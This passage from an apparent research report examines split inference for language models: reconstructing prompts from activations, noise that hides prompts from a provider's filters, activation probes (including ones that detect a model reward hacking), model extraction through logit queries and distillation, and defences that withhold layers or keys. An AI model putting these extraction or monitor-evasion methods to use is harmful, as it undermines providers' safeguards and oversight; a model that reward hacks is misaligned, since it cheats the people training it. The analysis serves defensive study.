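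The experiment also compared attackers who had the client's exact layers with attackers who had only the public version from before fine-tuning. At the sixth layer, having the exact layers raised token recovery from activations by only 0.6 percentage points, so ordinary fine-tuning of the exposed layers did little to keep the server from recovering the text. The experiment did not cover a client that alters its layers to mislead the server.

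The type of text made a bigger difference. A simpler attack on GPT-2 recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia, 65% from computer code and all of them from synthetic medical notes. The notes followed templates, so the last figure is weak evidence about real patients' records, which are less regular.

A provider could more plausibly use reconstruction for investigations than for live screening, storing the activations and reconstructing a prompt only when something else about the account looked suspicious. In a comparison on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, Fan and Wang needed an average of 7.2 minutes to reconstruct each general question on a desktop graphics card. They also estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, but their timing of 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 search steps implies nearly seven minutes. Faster hardware would shorten this, but a user waiting for a reply would notice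 a delay of even a few seconds.

### Adding noise to protect the prompt

Users who want privacy can have their software alter the activations before sending them. Fan and Wang tested two common methods, adding random noise and setting the weakest activations to zero. For two small models, the table gives the share of tokens they recovered from the general questions.

| Change to the activations | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Falcon3, 1 billion weights |
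|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Random noise, strength 0.1 | 86.8% | 93.1% |
| Random noise, strength 1 | 2.9% | 68.0% |
| Weakest 50% set to zero | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Weakest 70% set to zero | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| Weakest 90% set to zero | 22.6% | 25.5% |

They describe the loss at 70% as modest, which fits the Falcon3 model better than the Qwen3 one. But with these methods, noise strong enough to hide the prompt also made the server's answers useless, and mild noise left most of the prompt readable.

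Fan and Wang then designed PriPert, a method that chooses the direction of the noise as well as its size, to cause large errors in the reconstruction but small ones in the server's output. In one example, a user asks why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies and roller coasters. At the strongest setting, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish, but the model still gave a sensible answer about fear. At a weaker setting, the model mistook the question for a popular saying.

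If noise of this kind works reliably, it would prevent a provider from reconstructing the prompt and running a text filter on it. A classifier attached to the server's layers might still recognize the subject, because those layers can only answer a question if enough of its meaning survives. If the client runs only the first layers, the server also has the answer as text, which it can screen. The experiments measured only reconstruction and the quality of answers, so it is unknown how much such noise would reduce a classifier's accuracy in detecting harmful requests.

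Partial protection can still leave private details exposed. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each activation with a decoy from earlier data. It cut the recovery of complete passages to 1.5% or less, but their attack still recovered 83% to 91% of individual tokens and 48% to 66% of people's names. A provider could probably tell what most of those passages were about, and a patient or client named in one could still be exposed. The defence also worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 27% to 32%.

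### Screening activations without recovering the text

A provider can screen a prompt without reconstructing it. A small classifier, often called a probe, can estimate from the model's activations whether the prompt has some property, such as containing a request for dangerous help. Developers usually train probes on examples that people have labeled. All three splits leave the middle layers on the server, so the provider could attach a probe there.

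Some detectors need no training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests individual neurons in open-weight models, chosen by examining the passages that activated them most and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A provider with a few thousand labeled prompts would probably do better with a trained probe.

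Other probes monitor the model's own behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to obtain a reward instead of doing its task. This shows that activation monitoring can be fast enough to run during generation. It is weaker evidence that probes can detect misuse, because a user's harmful intent may produce a different or less consistent signal than a model's cheating does.

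Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's recent models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its outputs reveal less about how it reached an answer.

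In an ordinary hosted service, activation monitors supplement filters that have access to the full text. If the client ran both ends of the model, these monitors would be the only check on content, unless the provider reconstructed the prompts. According to Lindsey, activation monitors still need improvement and evaluation.

The activations a server sees also raise a privacy problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewarded the first copy when the second rebuilt the activation accurately. Some of the descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. A server running the middle layers might therefore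 learn things about users that they never stated. A provider could program its monitor to report only whether a request looks dangerous, but users would have to trust the provider not to extract anything else from the same activations.

There appears to be no published test of whether a misuse filter or an activation monitor still catches harmful requests when a client runs part of the model. The monitoring results above come from unsplit models with normal activations in every layer. A provider would have to measure the loss in accuracy for its own split, including the effect of any noise it allowed clients to add.

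### Clients that don't follow the procedure

A dishonest client can send activations that don't come from any real text. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) describes a similar problem in split learning, where clients can corrupt training by manipulating what they send. The server struggles to detect the manipulation because it has no raw data for comparison.

The theorem about distinct prompts applies only to activations that an actual prompt produced, so it doesn't solve this problem. A monitor trained on ordinary activations may also give meaningless results on invented ones. The simplest remedy is for the server to require the prompt as text and compute the first layers itself. This adds little computation for the provider if the client was running only a few layers, but users lose whatever privacy the split offered.

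*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for the server to check the client's activations without seeing the prompt. The checks are meant to stop a client from using invalid activations to learn the server's weights, or from feeding back a different token from the one the model generated. They use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client would first prove that its activations correspond to an actual sequence of tokens of the right length. For each later token, it would prove that its new activations match the token the system has just produced. If either proof failed, the server would stop.

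These proofs would show that a text exists, but not that it is harmless. The server can't check the text in this design because the client and server run the private layers together under secure multi-party computation. This technique splits each secret number into shares that are meaningless on their own, and the two machines compute on those shares. The prompt and answer stay hidden from the server. The server could still limit or end the service, but the provider would have to build any content filter into the joint computation.

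Rathee and colleagues give no figure for the overhead of the proofs. A proof has to cover the arithmetic in the client's layers, so the overhead would probably grow with each layer the client runs. The joint computation is already slow without proofs. The best earlier system they cite took 23 seconds and 15.9 GB of traffic to produce the first token from a model with 137 million weights and a 1,024-token prompt. They estimate 6.5 minutes and 240 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Their own changes, which include running the public layers on the client in the ordinary way, made such systems between 3.6 and 11.3 times as fast. Even with the largest speedup, a user of the 7-billion-weight model would wait about 35 seconds for the first token, plus the time for any proof.

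## Copying a model through the answers it gives

Even if a provider keeps every weight on its own server, an attacker may be able to rebuild the model, or part of it, from what users are allowed to see. This is called model extraction. Users see the model's answers, and some services also return the scores behind them. The attacker may try to recover the actual weights or train a new model, called a surrogate, to behave like the original.

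Users of an ordinary hosted model see only its inputs and outputs (black-box access). Users of a split model see at least that much, so a split model is no harder to copy than a hosted one.

### Why scores expose the last layer

A language model's final step multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix of weights to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. If g stands for the activations and W for the matrix, the scores are

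z = W g

Mistral 7B computes 32,000 scores this way from only 4,096 activations, so the scores can't vary independently. In a tiny model with two activations, a and b, the scores for three tokens might be a, b and a + b. The third score always equals the sum of the first two, so every list of scores lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. Once an observer has two lists that are not multiples of each other, every later list is a combination of them. Similarly, Mistral 7B's lists of 32,000 scores all lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An observer can count the independent lists to find the width of the hidden layer, which is the number of activations it passes on for each token.

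In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this on open models whose widths they knew. For a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights, the count of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. For the smallest GPT-2, it stopped at 757 because that model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The same lists also determine most of W. An attacker obtains WG, where G is an unknown square matrix that mixes W's columns. Once corrected for G, the recovered weights for the six open models were at least 30 times closer to the real weights than random weights would be.

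### What researchers took from commercial models

No commercial service showed customers all its scores, but OpenAI and Google reported probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, a customer could recover the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini's team applied the method to five of its models. For two older models, ada and babbage, finding the width cost $1 and $2, and recovering the whole final matrix cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $200 and $800, and the team estimated that recovering the matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They did not recover those two matrices, in order to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

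These were the first exact weights anyone had taken from a deployed commercial language model, but they were a small part of it. In a model the size of Mistral 7B, the final matrix has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the matrix and no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the earlier layers do more than multiply by a matrix. The result matters for keeping weights secret, but nobody can use the final matrix alone to run the model or remove its refusals.

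OpenAI and Google changed their services before the paper came out, either blocking the attack or making it more expensive. The queries it relied on have since disappeared from the major models, according to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*

### What the scores leave undetermined

More recent work has examined how far such methods could go. Most current models scale their activations to a fixed length just before the final step, which places them on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid's shape narrows the unknown mixing matrix G down to a rotation. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains why no amount of further querying can remove the rotation. If O is any rotation and Oᵀ its reverse, then

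(W Oᵀ)(O g) = W g

A model with rotated activations and a matrix rotated to match gives exactly the same scores for every prompt.

Much more is undetermined below the final layer. Khilar built a toy network with 64 activations and one additional block of 32 units, and fed it inputs that used only 8 of the 64 directions. In one of the block's two matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could vary freely without changing any output. A version with 34 units also behaved identically. So no method can determine from the outputs which weights the provider has. The share of weights that could vary, 87.5%, follows from the inputs leaving 56 of the 64 directions unused, and it could be much smaller in a real model. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic designs as an open problem.

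This ambiguity protects the provider's exact weights but not the model's abilities, because someone who wants a working copy can use any weights that give the same outputs.

Many services show only the top few scores. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this hides. A model converts each score into a positive weight and divides by the total to get a probability. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and the service shows K of them, with weights that add up to S and a smallest weight of m. No hidden token can weigh more than m, so the hidden tokens' combined probability is somewhere between zero and

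U = (V − K)m / (S + (V − K)m)

If the vocabulary has ten tokens and the two shown have weights of 6 and 2, the eight hidden tokens together could have any share of the probability from zero to two-thirds (16/24). For a small Qwen3 model with 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.91 with 20 scores shown and 0.81 with 100. The uncertainty is much smaller if the service reports actual probabilities, as many do, because the customer can subtract the shown probabilities from 1 to get the hidden tokens' share. With 20 tokens shown, that share averaged 18%.

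The limit applies to what an observer can learn from a single position in a text. Nie and colleagues note that an observer may get around it by combining many positions or letting the model generate text.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains similar abilities. Developers often distill their own large models to make cheaper ones. An outsider can also distill a hosted model by collecting its answers to many prompts and training a student on them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of parameters, but describes many successful attempts to copy behavior.

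Nie and colleagues measured how much ability a student model gains from different kinds of access to a teacher model. For the teacher, they trained a Qwen3 model with 600 million weights on grade-school math problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same model without that training. They then repeated the test with a teacher trained to write short programs. The table shows how much of the teacher's added ability the students acquired.

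| What the student learned from | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores only | 12% | 46% |
| All scores | 56% | 44% |
| Answers the teacher wrote | 96% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the student saw the teacher's scores for existing text. In the last, it saw the teacher's complete answers, including the reasoning, and 2,000 of them were enough to copy the math skill. Hiding scores therefore made the math skill much harder to copy from existing text, but had no effect on copying from complete answers, which was the most effective method. A student trained on Wikipedia text with no teacher recovered 8%, so the top scores alone added little in math.

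The experiment favored the copier, since both models were small and started from the same weights. In a separate test with a teacher almost three times the student's size, training the student on the teacher's top scores brought its probabilities no closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about copying a frontier model into a different one.

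Providers of reasoning models often hide the step-by-step reasoning and show only a summary, partly to make distillation harder. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning that fits a given question, answer and summary. They applied it to outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained student models on the results. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 52.4% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 16.4% when trained on the summaries and answers alone. Some of that gain may have come from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning they used to train the first model.

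A second comparison better separates the effects of the two sources. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 31.6% on an engineering entrance exam after learning from the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after learning directly from the weak open model that had supplied the writer's examples. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs evidently helped, even with its reasoning hidden. But distillation can also do harm, as when the same Qwen model's score on the competition problems fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after it learned from DeepSeek-R1's bare answers.

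Imitation is a more serious problem for enforcing safeguards than the theft of a layer, because the provider can't monitor or switch off a student model that runs elsewhere. The teacher's refusals still have some effect, since the student can't learn from answers the teacher never gave. But the student can learn general skills such as programming from the answers to harmless questions, and its owner can then train it for other purposes.

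### The dispute over Chinese models

In the largest alleged case, Anthropic accused several Chinese competitors of large-scale distillation in February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Similar claims followed in July about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

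Three US agencies made much more specific accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, the six companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly used access resellers to get around regional restrictions and spread their requests over many services to avoid detection. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

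The dates in the advisory can't all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The companies may have used the later models for updates.

A Reuters investigation published in November, based on more than 300 documents, found that Chinese developers were using the output of American models to train smaller systems, according to Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026). News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) adds that it is unclear how common the practice is and how much it affects competition between China and the US.

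The evidence that distillation happens is much stronger than the evidence that it explains most of the companies' progress. The number of tokens taken doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because a few thousand good answers can teach a narrow skill, while billions of poor ones may add little. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the data from American models, but only the companies could do that.

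Other explanations overlap with distillation. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's own computing power, talent and data from what its developers obtain from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it may be easier to stop than the others. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

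Even a moderate contribution from distillation would matter for safeguards, because Z.ai publishes its models' weights, and anyone who downloads them could get skills copied from a hosted model. The quality of the best freely available model, which is the natural comparison for any split, therefore also depends partly on how well hosted services resist copying.

### What a client gains from holding part of the model

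Split learning gives an attacker readable weights for some layers and gradients from the server, neither of which customers of a hosted service get. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these help an attacker. In split federated learning, many clients train copies of the first layers at the same time, and the server trains the remaining layers and regularly averages the clients' copies.

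The main target was an 11-layer image classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 91.9% accuracy. The attacker was a client that knew the weights of its own layers and the design of the server's layers, but not the server's weights. The server returned gradients but not its predictions. The table shows the surrogates' best accuracy when the participants were fine-tuning an already trained model.

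| Layers withheld | Gradients, but none of the original training images | 1,000 training images, no gradients | 1,000 training images and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| 5 of 11 | 84.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| 8 of 11 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% |

The attacks that used gradients but no original images made up to 100,000 gradient queries. The 1,000 images were 2% of the original training set, and an entire classifier trained on them from scratch reached only 49.6%.

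An attacker with some training data got most of the benefit from the exposed layers. Adding gradients changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it. Gradients helped an attacker without the original data, who could still build a good surrogate when five layers were withheld but not when eight were.

Gradients were less useful when the participants trained the model from scratch, because the server's layers kept changing. With five layers withheld, the best attack without original images fell to 40%. A client with 5,000 images of its own still reached 89.9%, and 78.6% with eight layers withheld. Using those images alone gave 72.6%.

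The withheld layers were also harder to copy when the task was harder. When the task had 100 categories instead of ten, withholding five layers left the surrogate more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, withholding only two layers of a different network left its surrogate 10 points less accurate.

All these targets were image classifiers, so the study doesn't establish how many layers of a language model a provider would have to withhold. The layer counts are unlikely to apply to language models, which are far larger and have a more varied task than choosing among ten categories. This might make the withheld layers harder to replace, but attackers can also draw on enormous amounts of public text and on open-weight models that already work well.

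Split inference sends no gradients, but it does give users predictions. Li and colleagues withheld predictions in their study because older attacks succeeded easily with them. One such attack used 2 million queries and only artificial images to rebuild five withheld layers with high accuracy. A language model service can't withhold predictions, since its customers are paying for them. If the client runs the last layers, it can also use distillation to train a substitute on the server's activations.

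In the study, withholding more layers made extraction harder, but it also made it easier for the server to reconstruct the clients' data, as in the experiments on language models. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights in the client's layers during training to make those layers less useful to an attacker. This made the surrogates worse, but even the mildest penalty lowered the original model's accuracy from 91.9% to 90.4%.

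### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to return fewer scores. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the feature that lets customers adjust individual tokens' scores, or replacing it with a list of tokens to block. Developers who use the adjustments to keep answers in a required format would lose that tool. Hiding scores would also rule out designs such as AsymSpec, in which the server shares some of its probabilities with the user's device.

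Another defence is to add noise to the scores. In Khilar's toy network, noise made the recovered matrix less accurate but did not hide the width even at the highest level tested. Boyle and colleagues hid the width of Mistral 7B, a far larger model. They found that fresh noise for each request works poorly, because an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the noise away. About 40 repetitions were enough in their test. They therefore borrowed a technique from watermarking, which marks a model's text by making small changes to its scores. A secret key and the model's activations determine the noise, so the same prompt always gets the same noise and repeating it reveals nothing new.

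They measured the loss in performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Some versions first transformed the scores with a formula that kept them in the same order, so that the noise was less likely to change which tokens scored highest.

| Change to the scores | MMLU score | Did it hide the width? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | no |
| Random noise on a quarter of the tokens | 55.3% | yes |
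| Random noise on half of the tokens | 53.7% | yes |
| Fixed increase of 3 for a tenth of the tokens | 44.8% | yes |
| Reshaped, with a fixed increase of 1 for a quarter of the tokens | 56.7% | no |
| Reshaped, with random noise on a quarter of the tokens | 56.6% | yes |

The last version lowers performance by about one percentage point and barely changes how predictable the model's text is. However, the probabilities it reports are very different from the original model's, which would be a problem for customers who use them to judge the model's confidence. This version withstood every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried, but they leave a wider search for attacks to later work.

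None of this noise protects much against distillation, because a defence that preserves the quality of the answers also preserves their value as training material. To reduce that value, a provider has to limit who receives the answers or deliberately make some of them worse.

Query limits can slow both kinds of extraction. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of score adjustments for each prompt. The provider would have to count requests across all its customers, because an attacker could otherwise divide the work among many accounts. Keeping those records creates privacy risks. They also note that attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious patterns in queries. They did not measure the drawbacks of either proposal.

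The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious activity, since a campaign spread over several cloud platforms and resellers may look ordinary to each one. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers, and they would have little chance to complain because the changes are meant to go unnoticed.

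## Withholding a few layers

The experiments on image classifiers suggest that a provider has to withhold a large part of a model to stop a client from rebuilding the missing part. Several proposals for language models withhold much less. Some hide only a few percent of the weights. Others publish all the weights in an altered form and keep back only a small secret key or the right to approve each use.

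### Hiding the first layers instead of the last

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for hiding a small part of the model to guard against both theft and misuse. Their design, called SOLID, is meant for organizations, such as hospitals, that have to keep their data on their own premises. It keeps a few layers in secure hardware on the customer's premises and lets the customer read and fine-tune the rest. They published the peer-reviewed version in November 2025.

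An earlier system, DarkneTZ, hid the last layer. SOLID hides the first ones. To compare the two, Huang and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows the model's design and all the exposed weights. The attacker fills the hidden layers with random numbers and trains the resulting surrogate on the original's answers. They measure success by the distillation ratio:

R = surrogate's score on a test / original model's score on the same test

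If the original gets 60% of the questions right and the surrogate 45%, the ratio is 75%. A provider wants it as low as possible. Hiding every layer is the most a provider can do, so the aim is to find the smallest set of layers that lowers the ratio about as much when hidden. The ratio measures how well an attacker can copy the model's abilities, not whether any safeguard still works.

### A theorem about infinitely deep models

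Huang and colleagues support their choice with a theorem about a simplified model. Each layer takes a weighted average of all the tokens' activations and adds it to each token's own. The attacker has an imperfect copy of one layer, at a fraction α of the model's depth, and exact copies of all the others. The proof compares two kinds of growth:

1. Averaging preserves whatever the tokens have in common, so adding the average doubles this common part in every layer.
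2. The differences between tokens grow more slowly, by a factor of at most 1 + β per layer. β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the weights can be.
3. The imperfect layer gives the common part a new starting value. In a model with L layers, the remaining (1 − α)L layers then double it repeatedly, while the differences may have grown through all L layers.
4. As L goes to infinity, the common part swamps the differences if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, which means that α is less than α* = log₂(2/(1 + β)).

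Below α*, every token ends up with essentially the same activations, so the surrogate can't distinguish between tokens. If β is 0.5, for example, α* is about 0.42, and an error anywhere in the first 42% of the layers ruins the surrogate. Above α*, the theorem shows only that some models avoid this collapse for some inputs.

The theorem is a poor guide to real models, which have a finite number of layers and do much more in each layer than take averages. More seriously, the first two steps apply equally to the original model, so the original would also collapse on almost any input. The theorem therefore can't explain why a surrogate with a faulty early layer fails while the original works.

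Experiments give better evidence that position matters. When Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, the attack recovered almost nothing if the layer was among roughly the first 14 of 32, and the later the layer was after that, the more the attack recovered. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, the boundary was around layer 24. But in two smaller models, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection, and in the very small OPT-350M it was best to hide layers in the middle. Because the best position varies between models, a provider would have to test its own.

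### Deciding how many layers to hide

Running a full attack for every possible choice of layers would take a lot of compute, so SOLID uses a quicker measure called distillation difficulty. This is the surrogate's loss, or how badly it predicts text, before the attacker has trained it. The procedure fills the first layer with random numbers, measures the loss on about 1,500 examples, then does the same with the first two layers, and so on. It stops when the loss reaches 95% of what it would be if every layer were random. This gave two layers for Llama2-70B and one for each of the models with 7 billion weights.

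In Llama2-7B, the loss was 11.1 when only the first layer was random and 11.2 when every layer was, but only 3.1 when one layer near the end was random. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so making the first layer random is enough to make the model's predictions worse than blind guessing.

This shows how badly the model is broken but not how hard it is to repair. Huang and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the attacker's training changes the weights very little, because the attacker has little data compared with the size of the model. In their own attacks, the measure predicted the results well for four models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 (a higher loss went with a lower ratio), but the correlation was only −0.33 for OPT-350M. The assumption becomes less plausible as the attacker's data and training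 increase, which is when a provider would most need a reliable prediction.

### Results against small attacks

The main experiment covered five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. The attacker had 51,000 examples, half exam-style questions and half general instructions. Huang and colleagues tried three training methods, which were adjusting the whole surrogate, adjusting only the replaced layers, and training the replaced layers to imitate the hidden part's output. The table shows average distillation ratios for the first method. SAP-DP is a variant of an earlier design, SAP, that exposes the first six layers, hides the rest and adds noise to the model's output.

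| Layers hidden | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (DarkneTZ) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% |
| First one or two layers (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% |
| All but the first six (SAP-DP) | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% |
| All layers | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% |
| *Random guessing, for comparison* | *23%* | *26%* | *23%* |

The other two kinds of training gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B, with ratios of 22.4% and 22.6% for SOLID and 77% to 78% for hiding the last layer. Hiding only the last layer fails. On some tests, the surrogate of Llama2-7B scored higher than the original, perhaps because the attack data included questions in the same style.

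SOLID hides 1.25% of Llama2-70B's weights according to the paper's text, but 2.5% according to its table of results. The model has 80 layers, so these figures correspond to one layer and two. The detailed results for SOLID are identical to those for a version that hides the first two layers, so 2.5% must be right. That is still only about 1.75 billion of the 70 billion weights. The comparison with DarkneTZ is therefore between two hidden layers and one, but the extra layer doesn't explain the gap, because hiding the last two layers left a ratio of 74.9%.

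### Why 22% means nothing was recovered

The attacker's surrogate of Llama2-70B had practically none of the original's ability, even though its ratio was 22%. It scored zero on programming and on recalling trivia, and 0.01% on grade-school math, compared with the original's 53%. More than 99% of its average came from eight tests with a fixed set of answers, where guessing earns points. It got 23% of the questions right on MMLU, which offers four choices, and 51% on a test with two choices.

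The last row of the table shows the ratios for a surrogate that guesses at random on those eight tests and gets nothing right on the others. The ratios for SOLID and for hiding every layer are about the same as these, so the attack failed completely against both. This makes the result stronger in one way, but it also means the experiment can't show that hiding two layers is as safe as hiding all 80. A defence that barely defeated this attack would have about the same ratios as one that could defeat a far larger attack.

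Hiding two layers very likely protects a model less than hiding all of them. With every layer hidden, the attacker has to train a model with 70 billion weights from scratch, which nobody could do with 51,000 examples. Even at the maximum length of 512 tokens each, those examples would total 26 million tokens, while Meta trained the original on about 2 trillion. With two layers hidden, the attacker already has 97.5% of the weights. A wide range of budgets may be too small to train a whole model but large enough to replace two layers.

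Huang and colleagues tested larger attacks on Llama2-7B. With 500,000 examples instead of 51,000, SOLID's ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%, while the ratio for hiding the last layer rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. The extra data barely helped against SOLID, which is evidence that the missing layer is hard to replace. But half a million short examples is a small number for a company or a government. All three kinds of training also started from random layers, so the results don't cover attackers with a better starting point. No outside group appears to have published a replication of SOLID or an attack on it.

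In Llama2-7B, hiding about 1% of the weights stopped the attack from recovering math ability, while stopping it from recovering common-sense reasoning required hiding about 3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that technical abilities are harder to copy than others. This is encouraging for preventing misuse because, if it holds for larger attacks, a surrogate might regain ordinary conversation before the specialized skills that a provider worries about most.

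### Users can fine-tune almost everything

SOLID also lets customers adapt the model nearly as well as if they had all the weights. The table shows scores for Llama2-70B when customers could train none of the layers, all but the first two, or all of them.

| Subject | No layers | All but the first two (SOLID) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 53.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Programming | 24.9 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
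| Medicine | 53.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Law | 79.6 | 93.9 | 94.2 |

The same freedom probably lets customers remove refusals, as they can with an ordinary open-weight model. Removing refusals is a much smaller change than adding 19 points to a programming score. Customers don't need to know the hidden weights to do this, as long as the secure hardware runs those layers during training.

Huang and colleagues did not test this. They include "alignment" among the skills that customers can train, but they measure it with MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's answers in conversation, not whether it refuses harmful requests. They did test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. On Llama2-7B, jailbreaks succeeded 26.5% of the time with SOLID, 24.9% with SAP-DP, and 0% with a method designed to stop them. They acknowledge that SOLID offers little protection against these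 attacks, because it doesn't change the model's output.

Hiding more layers would leave customers fewer to train. With five layers of Llama2-7B hidden instead of one, the math score after fine-tuning fell from 29% to 21%, barely above the model's 20% without fine-tuning. Hiding more layers might also make refusals harder to remove, but removing refusals usually takes less training than learning math. Fine-tuning could therefore lose most of its value to honest customers before the provider gained much protection.

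SOLID therefore protects against customers running a copy without the secure hardware, but anyone who uses the hardware can still fine-tune the model and ask it anything. The provider could instead keep the hidden first layers on its own server and filter the text that reaches them, but customers would then lose the privacy SOLID was meant to give them.

### A secret rearrangement of the weights

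*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes withholding a key instead of layers. The developer of a Tiered Language Model publishes all its weights, and anyone who downloads them can run them as an ordinary model. The key is a list of swaps among about 5% of the weights. Some swaps exchange an attention head, a unit that brings in information from other tokens, with one in a different layer. Others exchange single neurons. The swaps change only the positions of the weights, but the rearranged model has abilities that the public one lacks.

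Swapping the weights of a finished model would simply break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements together:

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement, and all the other weights learn from the errors of both. This teaches the public arrangement to rely on the swappable weights as little as possible.
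2. The developer freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

The second step minimizes L_priv + βR, where L_priv is the keyed model's loss on the private data, R measures how far the public model's predictions have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version did not improve at it. After training on instructions, the keyed version won more than 85% of comparisons in an instruction-following test, and the public version won about 15%. The smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

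The method needs little extra computation or storage. In the setting that worked well with the least computation, it added about 5% to the computation for the initial training, and the public version of the smaller model needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. The key for the larger model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up less than 300 kilobytes.

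They tested three attacks, using the biographies:

- **Training on some of the private data.** An attacker without the key fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled none of the others, even after 100 passes through the data.
- **Guessing part of the key.** Random parts of the key were almost useless until the attacker had more than 90% of it.
- **Finding the swappable weights.** After the private training, these weights differ noticeably in size from the others. A simple detector found them with an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of about 54%. It didn't reveal which weights to swap with which.

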